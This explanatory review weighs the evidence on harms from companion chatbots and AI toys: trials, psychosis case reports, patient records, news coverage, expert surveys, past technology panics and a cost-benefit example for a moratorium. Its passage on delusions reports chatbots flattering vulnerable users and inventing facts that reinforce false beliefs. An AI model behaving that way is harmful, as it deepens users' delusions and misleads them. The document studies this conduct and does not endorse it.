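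In the largest experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions more eager to form a relationship and others less so. By the end, the friendlier versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, and the margin of error was narrow enough to make a large average effect unlikely.

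The friendly chatbots made people more attached. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the cold versions. Kirk and colleagues also estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more will show signs of dependency, which they define as growing sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. They call this figure the "number needed to harm". The pattern is a warning sign worth following up, but "harm" is a strong word for changes in two ratings when the chatbot's friendliness had no measurable effect on health.

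*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an observational study that followed Character.AI users for about a year, found that those who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being and spent less time with people in person. The link with well-being was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier use. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, which measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. People may have turned to the chatbot because they were already unhappy or had fewer friends around.

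*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, and its two measures gave different results. Chatbot use predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss of connection.

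The trials involved adults, including university students, so they can't show how a companion app affects a 13-year-old. They also measured averages, which can stay the same even if a chatbot helps most people slightly and seriously harms a few.

### Delusions

A trial with 2,000 people is too small to detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000. If none of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 daily users had suffered a psychiatric crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700, by the rule of three. Most evidence on chatbots and delusions therefore comes from doctors' reports about individual patients.

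*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He improved little after six weeks of medication and began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His psychosis started before the heavy chatbot use, so the case raises the possibility that a chatbot can prolong an illness, not that it caused one. The title of another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, attributes the psychosis to substance use.

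Psychiatrists have a plausible explanation for how chatbots could worsen delusions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a vulnerable person who uses a chatbot intensively may become more convinced of false beliefs because the chatbot flatters them and invents facts. Anthropic's analysis shows that such conversations happen.

The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that patients have long believed that radio and television were sending them messages. Chatbots may just be the latest technology to feature in delusions people would have had anyway. But a radio can't reply to a listener and agree with them, and the commentary says a fluent, responsive system may be more convincing.

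Case reports can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis, because some users would develop it anyway. In 2019 Hannah Jongsma and colleagues combined studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million people would have more than 200,000 new cases a year, and many of those patients would have used a chatbot shortly before they fell ill. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

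Patient records are a better source because they include people who came to no harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 (about 0.07%) whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, including worse delusions. The true figure could be much higher, because doctors rarely asked about chatbots, or lower, because a record of chatbot use doesn't prove that the chatbot did harm. The researchers also found patients who had used chatbots in helpful ways, such as to understand their symptoms.

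### Rare, common and unmeasured harms

The evidence supports very different degrees of confidence for different outcomes.

| Outcome | Best available figure | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| An AI toy collects data on a child | All three toys in Common Sense Media's tests | Common, and part of the design |
| A child sees inappropriate material through a chatbot | One in six users aged 9 to 17, at any time | Common, but of unknown severity |
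| A user shows signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% of ChatGPT users a week | Rare in any one week, with unknown causes |
| A chatbot could seriously distort a user's beliefs | One in 1,300 Claude conversations | Rare per conversation, with harm unconfirmed |
| A chatbot causes psychosis or suicide | Case reports and lawsuits | Not measured |
| A child is hurt after following a toy's advice | None | Not measured |
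| An AI toy slows a child's social or language development | None | Not measured |

The outcomes that look rare in the table are warning signs, not confirmed harms. A rate that is low per conversation can be high for certain people. If one conversation in 1,300 is seriously distorting, people who have five conversations a day, or about 1,800 a year, would average more than one such conversation a year. Anthropic found that these conversations mostly involve people who repeatedly ask for guidance on emotional decisions, so some users probably have many and most have none.

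Lawsuits such as the one over Sewell Setzer's death describe the most serious harm, but they can't show how often it happens. Families sue only when they suspect a chatbot and can find a lawyer, and nobody systematically checks the chat histories of other people who die by suicide. Researchers may also be able to measure the effect by studying changes in the products, such as Character.AI's decision in November 2025 to stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. They could compare how its former teenage users and similar teenagers who had never used it fared after the change.

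## Whether expert framing and news coverage match the measured risk

Commentary about dangers can match the facts in three ways. It can rank dangers correctly, so that people worry most about whatever does the most harm. It can give people a roughly accurate idea of how likely and severe each harm is. It can also come at the right time, once there is some reason for concern but early enough to prevent most of the harm.

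An expert can rank risks correctly but misjudge their size, or get both right but speak too late. Suppose that each year three toys injure 1, 10 and 100 of every 100,000 children who own them. An expert who puts the figures at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ranks the toys correctly but exaggerates each risk a hundredfold. Another who gives the exact figures, but only ten years after the toys went on sale, is too late to help most of the children.

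Nobody has figures like these for AI toys or companion chatbots. Researchers know much more about what kills people, so causes of death are a better test of how news coverage relates to danger in general.

### News attention and causes of death

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) covers 15 causes that accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023. It compares each cause's share of those deaths with its share of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths and terrorism killed 16 people.

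Our World in Data chose these three outlets partly because they span the political spectrum. All three divided their coverage in much the same way, so political bias explains little of the mismatch.

In the *New York Times*, terrorism's share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. The ratio is so large mainly because terrorism caused only sixteen deaths, about 0.0007% of the total. Even if the paper had given terrorism only one article in a thousand, the ratio would have been almost 150.

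Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so each death, though tragic, isn't new. Editors also know that readers prefer stories about murders to stories about kidney disease. Our World in Data doesn't think coverage should match deaths exactly, and there are good reasons for a difference. A murder may require an arrest, and a terrorist attack can start a war. Counting articles also doesn't show how they presented the danger, since an article that mentions a disease may be about a successful treatment.

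Still, heavy coverage may make a danger seem more common than it is. In a 2024 survey, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were highly concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely got any. Some of that gap probably exists because people in dangerous neighbourhoods have more reason both to worry about crime and to follow news about it.

News coverage of toys doesn't match recorded injuries. Scooters cause more injuries than any other toy in the United States, while there seem to be no recorded injuries from an AI toy's advice. Parents already know that a child can fall off a scooter, but few would guess that a talking bear might explain how to light a match. Reporters can therefore be right to cover AI toys more, as long as they don't imply that these toys injure more children.

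### Which AI harms get coverage

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which dangers of AI the news media stress. They collected links to English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, kept those from national news outlets, and managed to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o identify the negative effects of AI that each article described. It found that 16,312 of the articles (38%) described at least one.

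The table shows how many of those 16,312 articles mentioned each kind of harm. The shares add up to more than 100% because one article could mention several.

| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Emotional harm, over-reliance, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
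| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, encouragement of violence | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Apart from privacy, most of what experts say about companion chatbots and AI toys falls under cognitive harm or content safety. At most 22.5% of the articles mentioned either, and some of those were about other topics, such as fake nude images of celebrities. Allaham and colleagues find this low share surprising because such harms can be severe for the people affected. But they didn't measure how often the harms happen, so we can't tell from their figures whether 22.5% is too little attention or too much.

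GPT-4o also sorted the harms into categories, and it made many mistakes. The researchers checked it against 1,060 examples that two of them had hand-labelled, and kept only the six of 12 categories where it had found at least 70% of the cases. The ranking therefore leaves out several kinds of harm, including technical failures. In a few of the remaining categories, more than a third of the model's labels disagreed with the researchers'. Missed cases and wrongly added ones can partly cancel out in the totals. If the model finds 70 of 100 real cases and wrongly adds 41 others, the total is 111, which is close to the true number even though 41 of the labels are wrong.

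The bigger limitation for consumer AI is that the sample ends in October 2024, the month Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and a year before PIRG first tested an AI toy. Chatbots and children have probably received a larger share of coverage since then.

### Databases made from news stories

Checking news coverage against databases of AI incidents is partly circular because, as Allaham and colleagues point out, the databases document incidents largely as the news media describe them. This applies to both the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

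Suppose chatbots give dangerous advice to 1,000 teenagers and AI toys give it to 1,000 small children. Reporters find 50 of the teenagers and 5 of the children, and a database records all 55 cases. Going by the database, chatbots seem ten times as dangerous as toys and the news coverage appears exactly proportionate, although the true numbers are equal.

The databases are still useful for some comparisons. They group articles about the same event, so a researcher can see whether one death produced 500 stories while a similar one produced two. They also preserve cases that only a local newspaper covered. But researchers who want to know how common a harm is need records that are kept regardless of news coverage, such as hospital files. Østergaard's team searched Danish psychiatric records of this kind, although even there news stories may have prompted some doctors to ask about chatbots.

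### AI specialists and the public

Without good counts of harm, researchers often compare the public's fears with the opinions of AI specialists. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to judge statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person saw 15 of the 71 statements, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to scales from -100 to 100.

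The experts gave an average risk rating of 19, compared with 35 for the public. They rated usefulness at 15, while the public rated it at -5. Both groups' overall ratings of the scenarios were negative on average, at -4 for the experts and -20 for the public.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much weight each group gave to risk and benefit. Among experts who rated AI's benefits the same, those who rated its risks 10 points higher tended to give it an overall rating about 2 points lower. Among the public, the overall rating was 3.6 points lower. A 10-point increase in the benefit rating raised the overall rating by 6.2 points among experts and 7.0 among the public. Benefit therefore counted about 3.2 times as much as risk for experts and 1.95 times as much for the public.

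The experts were more positive about AI than the public because they saw less risk and more benefit, not because they weighed the two differently. Putting the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the equation for the public gives a predicted overall rating of about zero, slightly better than the -4 the experts actually gave.

The gap also varied by statement. The public thought it fairly likely that AI would lead to loneliness (26), while the experts thought it unlikely (-22). But the two groups gave nearly the same risk rating to AI reducing people's need for relationships (47 for experts and 45 for the public). The experts saw more risk than the public in an AI that "knows everything about me" (74 versus 61). These comparisons are rough because only about 25 experts rated each statement.

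The researchers also used the term "expert" loosely. They contacted about 450 people through their own networks and from lists of authors and conference speakers, and anyone with basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience could take part. More than half of the final 119 participants described their own knowledge as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert.

The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States with larger samples. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The expert figures represent only those who replied, since nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession well enough to adjust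 them.

Most AI experts are men, but that doesn't account for the gap in optimism between experts and the public. Although men were more optimistic than women in both groups, 36% of female experts expected a positive effect, compared with 22% of men in the general public.

McClain and colleagues found much more agreement between experts and the public about particular failures. In their surveys, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The two groups disagreed more about human relationships, with 57% of the public and 37% of experts highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that in June 2025, about half of Americans expected AI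 to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The experts may not be right about relationships. Trials of companion chatbots have had mixed results, and an expert can know how a language model works without knowing how a lonely person will respond to it.

AI specialists' opinions are an even worse measure of harm to young children. A machine-learning researcher can say how often a toy's filter is likely to fail and whether an update might fix it. Someone who studies child development knows more about how a four-year-old responds to a strange answer, and an epidemiologist knows how to find out whether children who own the toy fare worse than those who don't. Neither survey was designed to combine these kinds of knowledge, and neither compared the groups' views on AI toys. Experts' views may also depend on where they work. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities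 had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

Parents who worry more about AI toys than a computer scientist does are therefore not necessarily wrong. Judging whether their level of worry is justified would require measurements of harm or, until those exist, numerical estimates from people in several relevant fields.

### Earlier panics about children and technology

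People who think the alarm is exaggerated can point to a long history of similar alarms, including one about radio plays, which many parents today would prefer to phones. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how the American pediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Preston wrote that many of them consumed the dramas much as an alcoholic drinks.

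In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for the maladjustment of many children, and his work helped bring in laws restricting comics, but teenage aggression continued. Carol Tilley, a historian of comics who examined Wertham's papers, reported in 2012 that he had altered and exaggerated some of his evidence.

In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to minimise television's effects "simply because the literature does not contain straightforward, statistically validated research".

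According to Orben, these episodes follow a cycle. A new technology spreads and people worry about its effects on children. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look protective, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect children, so they start from scratch with crude questions, such as whether the technology harms everyone. Before they finish, a newer technology attracts the public's attention and the cycle repeats.

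Much of this fits AI toys. The warnings concern children, politicians have gained favourable publicity from them, and researchers are asking whether AI toys as a category help or harm, when the answer probably depends on the toy and the child. If experts were wrong about radio and comics, some of today's warnings may prove wrong too.

But a panic can end without anyone finding out whether it was justified. According to Orben, people usually stopped worrying about a technology because a newer one replaced it, not because research had reassured them. We also remember the alarms about radio and comics because they now seem funny, but warnings about lead paint, which also involved children and a popular product, were correct.

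AI chatbots also differ from radio because they can respond to what a child says, remember her worries and adapt their replies to them. Orben writes that it is only a matter of time before a harmful new technology appears. According to the University of Cambridge, she and another researcher later argued in *Science* that research on digital harms, from social media to AI, is too slow to let governments hold companies to account.

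### Warnings that came too late

The Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, shows what can happen when a company dismisses warnings about a children's product. Fisher-Price, which belongs to Mattel, began selling it in 2009. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that a congressional investigation found the company had ignored critical warnings from experts and foreign regulators. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2021) lists the design's conflict with long-standing advice on safe sleep for babies among the concerns that prompted the committee's inquiry.

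In 2018 the Consumer Product Safety Commission demanded information about deaths in the sleeper. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the committee, said Mattel resisted in private for nearly a year to avoid a recall. In April 2019 *Consumer Reports* linked the sleeper to 32 deaths, partly from data the commission had released by mistake, and Fisher-Price recalled it within days. By then the company had sold 4.7 million, according to CBS News' *Fisher-Price "ignored critical warnings" about infant sleeper*. CBS gives the commission's count of more than 30 deaths, while MPR News' *Fisher-Price ignored safety warnings even after infants started dying, report finds* (2021) reports more than 50.

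Fifty deaths among 4.7 million infant sleepers sold is about one per 94,000, too rare for a study of ordinary size to detect even if the sleeper caused every death. The experts who warned about the sleeper could do so without a death count because they already knew that babies are safer on a flat surface.

Some delays have been far longer. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, and Britain did not ban the last types until 1999. The agency suggests that such delays happen partly because the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, such as a factory's owners, while the harm from doing nothing tends to come later and to be spread among people who may not know what caused it.

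These cases have the opposite selection problem to the stories about radio. The agency chose warnings that proved right, so we can't tell from them how many similar warnings proved wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner tried to address this for the same agency in 2013, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four qualified. One was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, which reached 40 million people before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

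Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their cases came from critics' complaints rather than a representative list of warnings, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which warnings prove false. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes the MMR vaccine scare, because no government restricted the vaccine. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in news coverage, since the scare did its damage by changing what parents did. The definition would also exclude a needless panic about a chatbot if only parents and shops acted on it.

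In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) criticised an earlier publication of the same count for calling some highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence that anyone had been or could be harmed, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of a cause. Stricter criteria would move some of those cases into the unsettled group, but wouldn't automatically make them false alarms.

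Expert warnings about AI toys came early compared with those about the sleeper, but an early warning helps only if the danger is real. PIRG published its first tests before anyone had reported an injury, whereas warnings about companion chatbots reached most of the public only after teenagers had died.

### Acting before the risk is known

Legislators considering a moratorium on AI toys have to decide before they know how much harm the toys do. They can compare the expected harm a moratorium would prevent, plus the value of anything people would learn only because of it, with the benefits children would miss. The expected harm is the probability that the toys are harmful multiplied by the harm they would do if they were.

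This hypothetical example uses money only as a common unit. Suppose that a four-year moratorium keeps AI toys from a million children, who would each have got $20 more benefit a year from them than from ordinary toys. The moratorium then costs $80 million in lost benefits. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the toys are harmful, and that if they are, they do lasting harm to one child in 1,000 each year. If people value preventing each case at $100,000, harmful toys would do $400 million of harm over the four years. With a 10% chance of that, the expected harm is $40 million, which is less than the lost benefits, so the moratorium does more harm than good.

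The table shows how changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result.

| Hypothetical case | Expected harm avoided | Value of learning | Benefits lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $40 million | 0 | $80 million | -$40 million |
| The chance that the toys are harmful is 30% | $120 million | 0 | $80 million | +$40 million |
| The toys bring each child $5 of benefit a year | $40 million | 0 | $20 million | +$20 million |
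| The pause leads to a decisive study | $40 million | $64 million | $80 million | +$24 million |

Learning is valuable because it improves later decisions. Suppose the study shows for certain whether the toys are harmful, and legislators extend the ban for eight years if they are. The extension would prevent $800 million of harm and forgo $160 million in benefits, for a net gain of $640 million. Since there is a 10% chance that the study finds harm, its expected value is $64 million.

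That value supports a moratorium only if the study wouldn't happen without one. Researchers could run many trials while the toys are on sale, and this might be easier because families would already own them. California's ban doesn't require any research. A ban could even reduce what people learn, because researchers would have fewer children to observe using the toys.

The result also depends on what children do instead. If half of them turned to an equally harmful chatbot, the ban would prevent only half as much harm. Some people will reject adding everything up, because a small pleasure for a million children doesn't seem to make up for lasting harm to a few. They can give harm more weight. Doubling its weight in the starting case raises the expected harm avoided to $80 million, which equals the benefits lost.

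Orben objects that the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the maker of a technology, often neglects the technology's benefits. The comparison here includes those benefits but depends on guesses that new evidence could overturn. She discusses an alternative from David Collingridge, in which governments act early, keep monitoring the results and correct the policy as they learn. Giving a policy an expiry date doesn't achieve this unless someone collects evidence before then.

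The example also shows that a warning can be justified and still mislead people about the size of the danger. If the toys benefit each child by only $5 a year, the moratorium is worthwhile even with a 90% chance that the toys are harmless. An expert who believed those numbers could reasonably tell parents not to buy one. But the chance of lasting harm to any one child over four years would be only about one in 2,500, and a parent who heard the toys called "unacceptable" would probably imagine something much higher. A manufacturer could mislead the same parent in the other direction by truthfully saying that nobody has reported an injury. It would be more accurate to say that we don't know whether these toys harm children, but a child probably loses little by waiting.
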